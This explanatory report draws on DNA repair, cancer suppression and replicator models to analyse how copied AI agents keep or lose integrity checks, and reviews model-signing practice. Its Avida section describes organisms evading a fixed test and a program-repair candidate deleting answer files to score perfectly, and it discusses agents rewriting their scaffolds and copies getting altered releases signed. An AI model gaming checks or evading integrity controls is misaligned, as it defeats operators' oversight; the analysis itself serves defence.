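Mutators also arise in nature. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people, lines with faulty mismatch repair had 267 times the normal mutation rate, according to *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Changing conditions can favour such bacteria because useful mutations arise in them sooner. Once a population has adapted, harmful mutations build up in the mutators, and descendants with lower mutation rates can replace them.

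Herr, Ogawa and colleagues (2011), in *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*, found that proofreading and mismatch repair each corrected more than 99% of the errors that reached them. Yeast with a single set of genes could survive losing either system but not both. Populations tolerated mutation rates up to about 1,000 times normal and collapsed above that, a measured example of an error threshold.

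A few cells escaped. Of the 113 independent survivors the researchers collected, 39 had a second mutation in the faulty polymerase that made it more accurate, and the other 74 apparently had helpful changes in other genes. The proofreading site was still broken, but the best of the second mutations brought the overall mutation rate back to normal in cells with working mismatch repair. Selection can therefore favour either more or less accurate copying, depending on how close a lineage is to collapse.

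### People who inherit a faulty checker

People with Lynch syndrome inherit one faulty and one working copy of a mismatch repair gene, which greatly raises their risk of bowel cancer and some other cancers. *Mutational landscape of normal epithelial cells in Lynch Syndrome patients* (2022) reports sequencing 152 bowel crypts from ten patients. Crypts are tiny pits in the bowel lining, and the cells in each one descend from a single recent ancestor. The study found that normal tissue in these patients mostly mutated at the ordinary rate.

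One crypt that looked normal under the microscope had already lost mismatch repair and had extra mutations. In every tumour, the most recent common ancestor of the cells had also lost mismatch repair. One working copy of the gene is evidently enough for a cell, and extra mutations accumulate when the cell loses that copy too.

Inherited faults in polymerase proofreading can affect the whole body. *Increased somatic mutation burdens in normal human cells* (Robinson, Coorens and colleagues, 2021) studied 14 people who had one faulty copy of the gene for polymerase ε or polymerase δ, the other main copying enzyme. The table shows how many single-base mutations their normal bowel cells gained each year.

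| Inherited fault | New mutations per year |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Polymerase δ, two milder variants | 58 |
| Polymerase δ, stronger variant | 152 |
| Polymerase ε | 331 |

Sperm from the four men tested also had more mutations than normal, so the extra errors can reach the next generation along with the faulty gene. Eleven of the 14 people had had five or more bowel growths, and five had developed bowel cancer before the age of 50. But apart from tumours, people with these faults show no obvious signs of early ageing. The extra mutations fell disproportionately outside the protein-coding parts of the genome, which may be one reason cells tolerated them so well.

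A very early embryo is an unusual example of a copy that doesn't yet use its own checker. For the first few divisions, it relies on enzymes already in the egg. A faulty polymerase gene from the father therefore has no effect until the embryo switches on its own genes. If the faulty gene comes from the mother, the egg already contains faulty polymerase, so extra mutations appear from the start.

A working second copy of the gene still makes a large difference for some variants. *Discovery of recessive effect of human polymerase δ proofreading deficiency* (2024) examined a family with one of the milder variants and found only a slight increase in mutation in people with one faulty copy. Their tumours, which had lost the working copy, had more than 100 mutations per million bases.

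### Why lineages survive

Mutations seldom hit the checker because it occupies little of the genome. The five main *E. coli* genes for proofreading and mismatch repair take up about 8,000 of the genome's 4.6 million base pairs, or 0.17%. A normal cell gains about one mutation every thousand divisions, so a mutation lands in one of these genes about once in 580,000 divisions, and many such mutations do no harm. In each generation, though, a culture of a billion bacteria would still produce about 1,700 cells with a new mutation in one of these genes.

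Overlap between repair systems limits the damage. In yeast, polymerase δ can remove errors that polymerase ε leaves behind, according to *How asymmetric DNA replication achieves symmetrical fidelity* (2021). Yeast also has two partly overlapping mismatch repair pathways. *Genome-wide contributions of the MutSα- and MutSβ-dependent DNA mismatch repair pathways* (Kadyrova, Mieczkowski and Kadyrov, 2023) found that losing one pathway raised the mutation rate about 17-fold and losing the other raised it about 4-fold. The bacterium *Mycobacterium smegmatis* lacks the standard mismatch repair system, and *The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis* concludes that some other mechanism must make up for it.

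Animals and plants have two copies of most genes, so a cell that loses one copy of a repair gene usually still has a working one, as in Lynch syndrome. Second copies of other genes also mask many of the harmful mutations that get through when proofreading or repair is weaker. Yeast cells with two sets of genes can survive the loss of both proofreading and mismatch repair, though they grow slowly and mutate at 10,000 times the normal rate. The same loss kills yeast with one set.

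Redundancy protects less when a faulty part causes damage than when it merely fails to help. A person with one faulty gene for polymerase ε still makes good polymerase ε from the other copy, but the faulty molecules copy DNA too. That is probably why one bad copy raises the mutation rate nearly sevenfold, even though polymerase δ can correct some of the errors.

Natural selection removes many of the lines whose repair has failed. *E. coli* without mismatch repair gains a mutation about every eight divisions instead of every thousand, and in stable conditions its descendants eventually do worse than their competitors. Selection doesn't depend on the cell's own checker, since a cell with a broken checker has to survive in the same environment as every other. (Animals also kill off many badly damaged cells, partly through a protein called p53.)

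Selection would be a slow and wasteful safeguard for AI systems. It works in biology because cells are vastly numerous and most are expendable. An operator with twenty copies of an agent would have too few to let the faulty ones fail one by one.

### Where the comparison with software fails

DNA repair compares a new strand with its template and has no reference value for the whole genome. Once an error escapes repair and the cell copies it, the two strands match, so repair enzymes can't detect the mutation. Software can detect changes inherited from earlier copies by checking against a hash of the first original.

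Cells also tolerate a level of error that would be unacceptable in most program code, and they could easily be more accurate. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* (2025) reports that deleting any one of four *E. coli* genes lowers the mutation rate by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. Those genes may be worth keeping for other reasons, or the benefit of fewer mutations may be too small for selection to act on. In either case, evolution has produced copying that is accurate enough for survival, whereas an engineer can require an exact match.

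DNA repair also has no defence against someone who changes both strands to match, because this leaves no mismatch to find. Some viruses insert their own DNA into a cell's genome, and cells need other defences against them. But a virus doesn't plan its changes around a particular check, as a person altering an AI system could. The long success of DNA repair is therefore good evidence that copied checkers can control accidental errors, but almost no evidence that they can stop deliberate alteration.

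## Cancer suppression, and selection for copies that lose their checks

Cancer is the best-studied case of copies that spread because they have lost a check. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, according to Wiley, so some cells lose important genes despite DNA repair. Most of these losses do little harm, but a few let a cell keep dividing when it should stop. Its descendants can then outnumber the healthy cells around them and form a tumour.

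### How a rare fault becomes common

The argument that selection favours copies without checks has three premises:

1. Copies differ, and later copies inherit the differences.
2. Some variants have lost a check.
3. Losing the check lets them copy faster or for longer.

If all three are true, variants without the check will eventually dominate any large population that keeps copying.

Selection doesn't always favor copies that lose their checks. When an operator loads a whole fleet from one master, the copies have no descendants to inherit a fault. Losing a check also brings no advantage if the check is quick and rejects only copies that couldn't have copied themselves anyway. It can even be a handicap, as it eventually is for bacteria that lose mismatch repair in stable conditions. Selection is most likely to remove checks that are slow or that reject copies able to copy themselves.

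Where selection does operate, a small advantage is enough for copies that lose their checks to spread. In an earlier example, each copying had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the checker stuck on "pass". The table shows what share of a large population would have stuck checkers if such copies also left slightly more offspring.

| Extra offspring per generation | After 100 generations | After 500 | After 1,000 |
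|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 21% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

An engineer who correctly measured that the checker breaks 1 time in 10,000 would still badly underestimate how many copies end up without a working checker.

The spread of one fault also makes the next more dangerous. If two independent checks each break once in 10,000 copyings, both break in the same copying once in 100 million. But after half the population has lost the first check, about one copying in 20,000 produces a copy with neither. Many cancers develop through a series of such steps.

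### Checks inside and outside the cell

The body has several layers of defence, and most of them are inside the cell they are supposed to control.

| Layer | Effect | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-cycle checkpoints | Pause division while DNA is damaged or incomplete | Inside |
| The protein p53 | Responds to damage by stopping division or starting cell death | Inside |
| Programmed cell death | Destroys the cell | Inside, though some signals come from outside |
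| Telomeres | Limit the number of divisions | Inside |
| Immune surveillance | Kills cells that look abnormal | Outside |

Ellery's *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022) reviews most of these layers for ideas engineers could use. The protein MDM2 normally keeps another protein, p53, at a low level. Damage to the cell separates the two, and p53 then switches on other genes. One makes p21, a protein that stops the cell dividing. Others start apoptosis, the main form of programmed cell death, in which the cell takes itself apart and its neighbours absorb the remains. A damaged cell may instead become senescent, staying alive but never dividing again.

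Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. The copying enzymes can't reach the very end, so a telomere loses 50 to 200 bases at each division. It starts with 10,000 to 15,000, and the cell stops dividing when 4,000 to 6,000 are left, typically after about 50 divisions. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild telomeres, and does so in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Most other cells keep telomerase switched off but still have the genes for it, so they carry the means to reset their own division counter.

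Immune cells are also copies, descended from the same fertilised egg as the cells they inspect. But they belong to a different line, so they don't inherit a mutation that arises in a bowel cell. A copied checker can therefore be independent of what it checks, provided their lines separated before the fault appeared. Immune cells and bowel cells would both inherit a fault that was already in the egg.

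The inspection still depends partly on the cell being inspected. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and a tumour can escape some immune cells by displaying fewer. Ellery mentions one response, an engineered immune cell that recognises either of two surface proteins, so a tumour has to lose both to escape it.

### How tumours get past the checks

TP53, the gene for p53, is mutated in more than half of all cancers, according to the review *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology*. The share ranges from under 5% in cervical cancer to 90% in ovarian cancer. But nearly all cervical cancers involve a virus that makes a protein that destroys p53. Other tumours make too much MDM2, which has a similar effect. Counting mutations therefore underestimates how often tumours lose the p53 check.

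Telomerase is active in 85–90% of human tumours. Most of the others lengthen their telomeres by copying sequence from one telomere to another. Nearly every tumour has therefore got past the division limit, but these figures don't show how often the limit works, because they leave out the abnormal cell lineages that ran out of divisions while they were still too small to notice.

A cell normally has two working copies of each gene that suppresses tumours. In 1971 the geneticist Alfred Knudson used this to explain retinoblastoma, an eye cancer in children. Some children develop several tumours, often in both eyes, while others develop a single tumour, usually later. Knudson proposed that a tumour needs two mutations, or "hits". Children with the inherited form are born with the first hit in every cell, so a tumour needs only one more. In the other children, both hits have to occur in the same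 line of cells.

Suppose that 3 million cells are at risk and each hit has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given cell. A child born with the first hit would develop three tumours on average, while a child born without it would have about a 3 in a million chance of developing one. Starting with two working copies of the gene instead of one therefore reduces the expected number of tumours by a factor of a million.

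People born with one faulty copy of TP53 have Li-Fraumeni syndrome and about a 90% lifetime risk of cancer, according to the review *Peto's Paradox*. TP53 does not fully fit the two-hit model, because p53 molecules work in groups of four and one faulty molecule can impair the whole group. The remaining good copy therefore gives less protection than an independent backup would.

### Peto's paradox

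The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that large, long-lived animals don't get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones, although we would expect them to if every cell has some chance of starting a cancer. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, but their cancer rates differ by much less.

Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, calculates how much extra protection a large animal needs. For small risks, the chance of a given cancer is

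*p* = *C*(*ukT*)^*M*

where *C* is the number of cells at risk, *u* the mutation rate, *k* the number of divisions per year, *T* the number of years and *M* the number of mutations a cell needs to become cancerous.

Nunney starts with the rock hyrax, a 3-kilogram relative of the elephant, and assumes that bowel cancer needs four mutations and affects 0.1% of hyraxes. With an elephant's weight and reproductive lifespan, and everything else unchanged, the formula gives about 1,700 bowel cancers per elephant. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, elephants would need either a mutation rate 36 times lower or cells that take 3.6 more mutations to become cancerous, which is roughly two extra suppressor genes with two copies each. For liver cancer, the mutation rate would have to be 217 times lower, but one extra mutation would nearly be enough.

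Extra checks work so well because *M*, the number of mutations a cancer needs, is an exponent. In the elephant's bowel, *ukT* is about 0.019, so each further mutation needed cuts the risk to about a fiftieth. This assumes the mutations are independent. A single mutation that disabled several suppressor genes would count as only one step.

Four publications in 2025 disagreed on whether Peto's paradox exists. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed post-mortem records from 263 species and found that larger species have more cancer. They also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have less cancer than their size would predict. The Asian elephant has about the rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

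Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto never claimed there was no correlation. They say the puzzle is that the increase is much smaller than the theory predicts. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, makes the same objection. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, argues that the strict version of the paradox is false and a looser one is true.

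Lynch also compares elephants with hyraxes, using a simpler formula in which cancer risk rises with body size and with the sixth power of lifespan. Elephants are about 1,300 times as heavy and live about three times as long, so their risk should be about 1.4 million times as high. (Lynch gives 13.37 million, apparently because of a digit error.) The actual rate is about 4.5% in both animals.

Better data may change the size of the correlation. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven sets of zoo records and found that heavier mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, with wide uncertainty because many species had only a few dozen post-mortems. But Butler and colleagues and their critics both accept that large animals evolved better control of cell growth, and they disagree mostly about what to call a paradox.

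### Do elephants have twenty checkers?

Elephants seemed to show how evolution had added the extra checks. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) reported that African elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53, while humans have one. (These counts are per set of chromosomes, so a cell has twice as many.) Nineteen of the 20 are retrogenes, which arise when a cell turns a gene's RNA back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome.

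Researchers damaged the DNA of blood cells from 8 elephants, 10 people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome and 11 healthy people, according to The ASCO Post's *Multiple copies of TP53 tumor suppressor gene*. Elephant cells, which have the most copies of TP53, were the most likely to self-destruct, and cells from the Li-Fraumeni patients, which have the fewest, were the least likely.

Sulak and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, later found that some of the retrogenes are active and make elephant cells more sensitive to damage. The commentary *How elephants beat cancer* describes how adding them to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive too. The p53 protein usually starts cell death by switching on other genes, but *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that one retrogene can start it without doing so.

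However, Nunney found that the common ancestor of the 19 retrogenes was already cut short, from 390 amino acids to 157, and that 14 of the 19 now code for 88 or fewer, so they are not spare copies of p53. Their number fits a model in which duplicates accumulate by chance, with no sign that selection favoured them. Nunney allows that one or a few may have become useful, which would be consistent with the cell experiments. Elephants probably have stronger cancer suppression than their small ancestors, but the number of TP53 copies is a poor measure of it.

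Bodies have other ways to suppress cancer besides killing suspect cells. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* found that elephant cells also respond to one kind of DNA damage with a strong p21 signal, which may stop division long enough for repair.

These defences evolved because a tumour can kill the animal it grows in. Selection among cells favours the fastest dividers, but selection among animals favours those that keep such cells under control. Freitas and Merkle include this conflict in their survey of self-replicating machines. A population of independent machines has no counterpart to the body, so unless an operator removes the fast copiers, selection only favours them.

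### Counters and kill codes for machines

Ellery proposes a version of telomeres for self-replicating machines on the Moon. Each machine's program would sit in magnetic memory with a tail of blank cells, and the machine would physically remove one cell before each replication. Once the tail was gone, the machine could no longer replicate. Ellery prefers physical removal to lowering a stored number because removal is more robust.

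A dividing cell becomes two daughters, both with shorter telomeres, but a machine that builds another machine still exists afterwards. If only the offspring had a shorter tail, the parent could go on building forever, so Ellery's design shortens both tails.

The plan for two offspring per generation over thirteen generations, about 1.6 million machines in all, needs a second counter to limit offspring in each generation. Ellery warns that a malfunction in this counter could cause uncontrolled replication, and compares it to the failure of telomerase control in cancer. As a last resort, a stored program would disable the neural networks of any machine that started a third offspring.

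Suppose each replication has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a machine whose tail no longer gets shorter. Over 1.6 million replications, there is about an 80% chance that at least one such machine appears. By then every healthy line has reached its limit, so only the faulty line is still copying. Reducing that 80% chance to 1 in 1,000 would require a failure rate below about 6 in 10 billion per replication. Ellery concludes that self-copying machines need several layers of protection. This is sensible for the same reason as in Knudson's model, as long as one fault can't disable several layers.

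Some models of self-copying space probes include checks on altered copies. Researchers have suggested that mutated probes might stop recognising the originals and consume them for materials, which could explain why astronomers have never seen any probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, found that in many versions of this scenario, large numbers of the original probes could survive alongside the mutated ones.

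*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) describes a model in which mutant probes prey on the original ones. Unlike foxes, which starve without rabbits, the mutants can also mine asteroids, so they keep multiplying after the originals become scarce. Eventually they consume the originals faster than the originals can reproduce. The originals die out, and the galaxy ends up about as full of probes as before, all of them mutants.

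Chen and colleagues also consider a "kill" code that would shut down any new probe that differs too much from the original design, and they compare it to apoptosis. They advise against linking it to the system that gathers materials, because one mutation might then affect both systems and produce probes that consume only the originals. They also recommend against any such programming at all, because their goal is to keep probes spreading even if mutants replace the originals. Anyone who worries about runaway copying would consider that outcome a failure.

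Wiley argues from the body's success against cancer that self-replicating probes pose little danger. Exploring the galaxy would take 100 billion replications, which is 100,000 times fewer than the cell divisions in one human life. By this reasoning, the risk of a "cancerous" probe should be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that one replication isn't equivalent to one cell division, because a probe would have many parts comparable to cells, as well as complex software. The comparison also assumes that probes have an immune system, which they may not. And a line of faulty probes could go on copying, whereas a human cancer almost always dies with its host.

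### Evolution in digital organisms

The Avida system lets researchers watch selection act on small programs, called avidians, that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Each avidian is a string of instructions from a set of 26, and the experimenter chooses the mutation rate.

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated 3 billion random strings and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most more than doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations, but about 3% did not. The longer replicators, with 15 or 30 instructions, made inexact copies even with the mutation rate set to zero, because their own copying code introduced changes.

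Replicators can also be good at one kind of evolution and bad at another. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015) sorts replicators into two classes and links how each class copies itself to a trade-off in their ability to evolve.

Another Avida experiment shows how selection can defeat a check outside the copies. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop organisms from evolving faster replication. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how he paused the system at every mutation, tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise.

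The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

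Variants that happened to pass the test left more descendants, which looked like deliberate evasion but involved no planning or awareness of the test. The same collection describes a program-repair system that scored candidate programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which the scoring program gave it and the others perfect marks. Selection can therefore produce some of the failures that engineers expect only from an attacker, including the loss of the reference value.

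### Are engineered systems too brittle to evolve?

A common reply is that almost any random change to an engineered machine will stop it working, so selection has no useful variants to act on. Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might be able to design replicators in which every mutation is fatal. They note that designs that specify each part directly tend to break easily when mutated, while those that specify rules for growth, as an embryo's genes do, tolerate more mutations.

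The Avida results give this reply limited support. The standard ancestor, which a person wrote by hand, developed new abilities less often than any of the 58 random replicators of the same length, but it still did so in one of ten runs.

Neural networks are much less likely to be brittle, since they still work after developers round every weight. Freitas and Merkle expect machines designed by evolutionary algorithms to tolerate small changes, as organisms do, because both arise through small changes that worked. Training also adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps, so the same reasoning applies to them.

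But tolerance doesn't guarantee evolution, because a variant must also make more copies of itself than its rivals do. An avidian with 15 instructions has only 375 possible single-instruction changes, and the experiment's population of 3,600 could produce about that many in one generation. A 27-billion-parameter model has 432 billion bits. If a thousand agents each had one random flip per generation, they would need over 400 million generations to make as many flips as there are bits. This overstates the difficulty, because many different flips could have the same effect, but random damage to weights still looks like a slow way to produce a model that makes more copies of itself.

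The scaffold could change much faster. Its code is brittle, since a random bit flip often breaks it, but agents don't edit their scaffolds at random. In Anthropic's replication study, the notes that small models left for later copies made those copies much better at the setup task. The brittleness argument concerns random physical errors, which Freitas and Merkle contrast with the deliberate changes a designer makes to move from one working design to another. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold makes deliberate changes, so brittle code gives little protection against them.

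## Digital signatures on weights and agent software

Someone who deliberately alters an agent can usually alter its integrity check to match. Digital signatures make this much harder because creating a valid signature requires a private key that the agent never needs to carry.

### What a forger needs

| Check | What someone needs to pass off an altered file |
|---|---|
| Checksum | Nothing secret |
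| Cryptographic hash | Nothing secret, but the ability to replace the reference hash |
| Keyed code | The secret key, which every checker also holds |
| Digital signature | The private key, which no checker needs |

A checksum catches nearly all accidental changes, but its formula is public and simple, so anyone can work out a change that leaves the checksum the same.

Nobody has published a shortcut for finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Finding a second file that matches a given file's hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts, so a forger has to replace the stored hash. A dishonest publisher could more easily prepare two files with the same hash, show one to inspectors and send the other to users, but even that would take about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts.

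A keyed code, or message authentication code, is computed from the data and a secret key. It works well between two parties who trust each other, but anyone who can check a code can also produce one. If every copy of an agent carried the key to check its offspring, every copy could also produce valid codes for altered offspring.

Digital signatures use one key for signing and another for checking. In a small example of the RSA method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 5, the signer raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 14. A verifier cubes 14, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. To work out the private key from the public one, a forger would have to find the factors of 33. This is easy for 33, but real keys commonly use numbers with 617 digits, and no published method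 can factor those on existing computers.

### Signing and verifying a model

A model is a folder of files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. A signing program hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and stores the signature beside the model.

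The user's program checks the signature on the manifest with the public key. If the signature is valid, the program hashes the files on disk, compares each hash with the manifest, and rejects the model if it finds any mismatch. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a small IBM model, which passes the check, then fails it after someone deletes the model's configuration file.

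A signed manifest, which lists the hash of every file, prevents someone from passing off a mix of genuine files from different releases as a single release. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but every signature in such a mix would still be valid. A single hash of the whole folder would also detect the mix, but the publisher would have to rehash everything after every small change. With a manifest, changing a 2-kilobyte prompt stored beside 54 gigabytes of weights requires only hashing the prompt and signing the new list.

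CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it, because someone could alter the files in between. Frequent checks take time, and Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters on an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds. At that rate, the 27-billion-parameter model from earlier examples would take about seven minutes. Their system hashes models on the GPU as they load, up to 269 times as fast.

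### Keeping the private key out of the copies

The publisher can keep the private key on a machine where no copy runs. An agent that copies itself exactly can pass on the original signature, which will still be valid in the hundredth generation. But if the agent alters a copy, it can't produce a valid signature for the altered copy. The check also catches inherited errors because it compares each copy with the publisher's manifest rather than with its parent.

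Signatures also give a clear rule for authorised changes. A manufacturer that fixes a fault in its robots' controllers can sign the new version, and each robot can accept it without first receiving a new reference hash.

Even with signatures, a copy's report about its own integrity is weak evidence, because each copy carries the verifying code and the public key it trusts, and someone who can rewrite the copy can replace either. Signatures help because any other machine with a sound verifier and the right public key can check the copy without holding a secret.

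The public key is much easier to protect than the weights. It is small (32 bytes in Ed25519, a common signature method) and can stay the same for years while the software changes, so manufacturers can put it in hardware that ordinary software can't rewrite.

Publishers differ in how carefully they deliver the key for checking signatures. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells users to download the trusted certificate from the same repository that holds the skills. Anyone who gained control of the repository could replace both the certificate and the skills, and only users who had saved the earlier certificate would notice. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* has users fetch a certificate from DigiCert, an outside company, and compare hashes that IBM publishes on its own website. This arrangement would be harder for an attacker to defeat.

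Someone could also tamper with the verifying program before it reaches the user. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the program's own hash when installing it. This is sensible, but the user then relies on whoever supplied that hash and on the installer that compares it. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the verifying user's system is secure.

Keeping the private key away from an agent doesn't help if the agent can get something signed on request. Many software projects use an automated workflow to build and sign each release. In December 2024, someone compromised the software project Ultralytics, and the first malicious releases came out of its own release workflow. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that those releases carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from. A later batch, uploaded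 with a leaked password-like token, had none. The attestations helped investigators separate the two batches, but they would have reassured anyone who installed the first one. An agent with permission to run such a workflow could get a malicious release signed without seeing the key.

### Certificates, public logs and revocation

A public key is just a number, so users need a way to tell whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person, company or program. The organisation that signs it, called a certificate authority, may have its own certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root that the user's software already trusts. Users can therefore check the keys of thousands of publishers by trusting one root. But if an authority makes a mistake or loses control of its key, an impostor can get a valid certificate.

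A private key can also be stolen, which is especially dangerous if the publisher uses the same key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces long-lived keys with ones that last about ten minutes. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate for a new key, signs the model and discards the key. Users then have to trust the company that runs the login, and the publisher has to protect the account.

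Copies also need evidence of when the publisher signed, since they usually check the signature long after the certificate has expired. *No, not RSA-2048* (December 2026), by the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw in how Sigstore handled this evidence. With a single stolen login token, an attacker could have kept producing valid signatures forever under a certificate meant to last ten minutes. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes in three programming languages the same day. Copies that carry an older verifying library may still be exposed, so a copied checker can inherit its designers' mistake even if nobody has tampered with it.

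Sigstore also records each signing in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot otherwise change unnoticed. The log hashes its entries, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until a single hash covers the whole list. Showing that a model's signing is in a list of a million entries takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which the publisher can store beside the model.

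If a rogue insider signs a model in a company's name, the log makes the entry public, and the company will see it if it is watching the log for its own name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* slightly overstates this by presenting the log as a way to prevent such releases, since the insider could still sign the model. The log's operator must also show everyone the same list, so outsiders need to compare what they see. Even a perfect log won't show how many copies of a signed model exist, because it records only signings and an agent can copy the model without a new signature.

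Revocation means withdrawing trust from something previously valid. A certificate authority can publish a list of withdrawn certificates, but this helps only if the verifier can get a recent version. If the verifier accepts a certificate when the list is unavailable, an attacker can defeat revocation by blocking the connection. If it rejects the certificate instead, a network failure can stop every machine in a fleet.

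Short-lived certificates reduce the need to revoke keys, but they don't withdraw a bad model. In Sigstore, the model's signature stays valid by design after the certificate expires. The manufacturer's signature on an old controller with a known fault also stays valid. Publishers can address both problems with a list of banned hashes or a minimum version number.

*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) introduces three projects, including The Update Framework, which gives its signed lists version numbers and expiry dates so that software can detect when it receives an old one. All of this depends on contact with the publisher, so a copy that has lost contact or is running without permission may never receive notice that its publisher has withdrawn it.

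### Who signs models and agent software

Model signing is recent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face, with more than 590,000 models at the time, supported signatures only on individual changes to a repository and had no stated policy on signing.

NVIDIA began signing all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue in March 2025. In April, a group from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of an open-source program for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, the group turned the program's file format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing, after the Open Source Security Foundation. Publishers can use it with Sigstore, company certificates or plain keys (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing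 (OMS) Specification*).

Other publishers followed that year. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, Google's model library, with automatically signing models on upload. IBM released its signed Granite 4.0 models at the start of October, according to Crouse's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (2025). By the end of that month, Cohere had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025).

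Model signing was still immature in 2026. IBM signs its Granite 5.0 models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks. In June, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that automated workflows could publish models without a stored password. This removes a secret that someone could steal, but it doesn't sign the model.

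Signing is more common for the ordinary code in a scaffold, much of which comes from public package registries. Nesbitt reports that npm, the main JavaScript registry, introduced optional signed statements of origin in April 2023. Since July 2025, npm has produced them by default for packages published through its newer, password-free method. PyPI, the main Python registry, made a similar system generally available in November 2024.

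Agents also load skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. NVIDIA scans its skills for hidden instructions and dangerous code, then signs each skill's whole folder. It describes the signing as a public experiment. Few skill registries let users check a signature after download.

An option in the verifying program determines whether a signed folder still passes after someone adds a file to it. NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict checking, which rejects the folder. But the example commands in its announcement make the program ignore unsigned files, so a user who copied those commands would get no warning about an added script.

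Some teams phase in enforcement of signature checks. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes a system that verifies signed descriptions of agents before letting them run on a cluster. In audit mode, the system records failures but blocks nothing, so operators can see which agents would fail before enforcing the checks.

### Fine-tuned and compressed weights

Any change to the weights, even a harmless one, invalidates the publisher's signature. CoSAI recommends that whoever fine-tunes or compresses a model sign the result, adding to the record of where it came from. A user then has to trust everyone who changed the model, as well as the original developer.

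Fine-tuning sometimes changes only a few layers of a network. Gan and Ghodsi's system can hash each layer separately, so a verifier can confirm that the other layers still match the original. This shows which layers changed but gives little assurance about the model's behaviour, since altering a few layers can change it substantially.

Compression changes almost every weight, so a developer's signature on the original model doesn't verify the compressed one. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own computers usually use a compressed version, often made by someone other than the developer. That person can sign the compressed file, but the signature shows only who made it and would be valid even if they had inserted a backdoor.

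A user could catch this by repeating the compression, but publishers rarely provide enough information. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face for one popular compressed format. None recorded the software environment that produced the files, partly because the format has no field for it.

In a trial on four repositories whose publishers disclosed more than most, researchers could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced 7 of 8 files exactly on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. The problem is therefore mostly poor record-keeping, and publishers could fix much of it with little effort.

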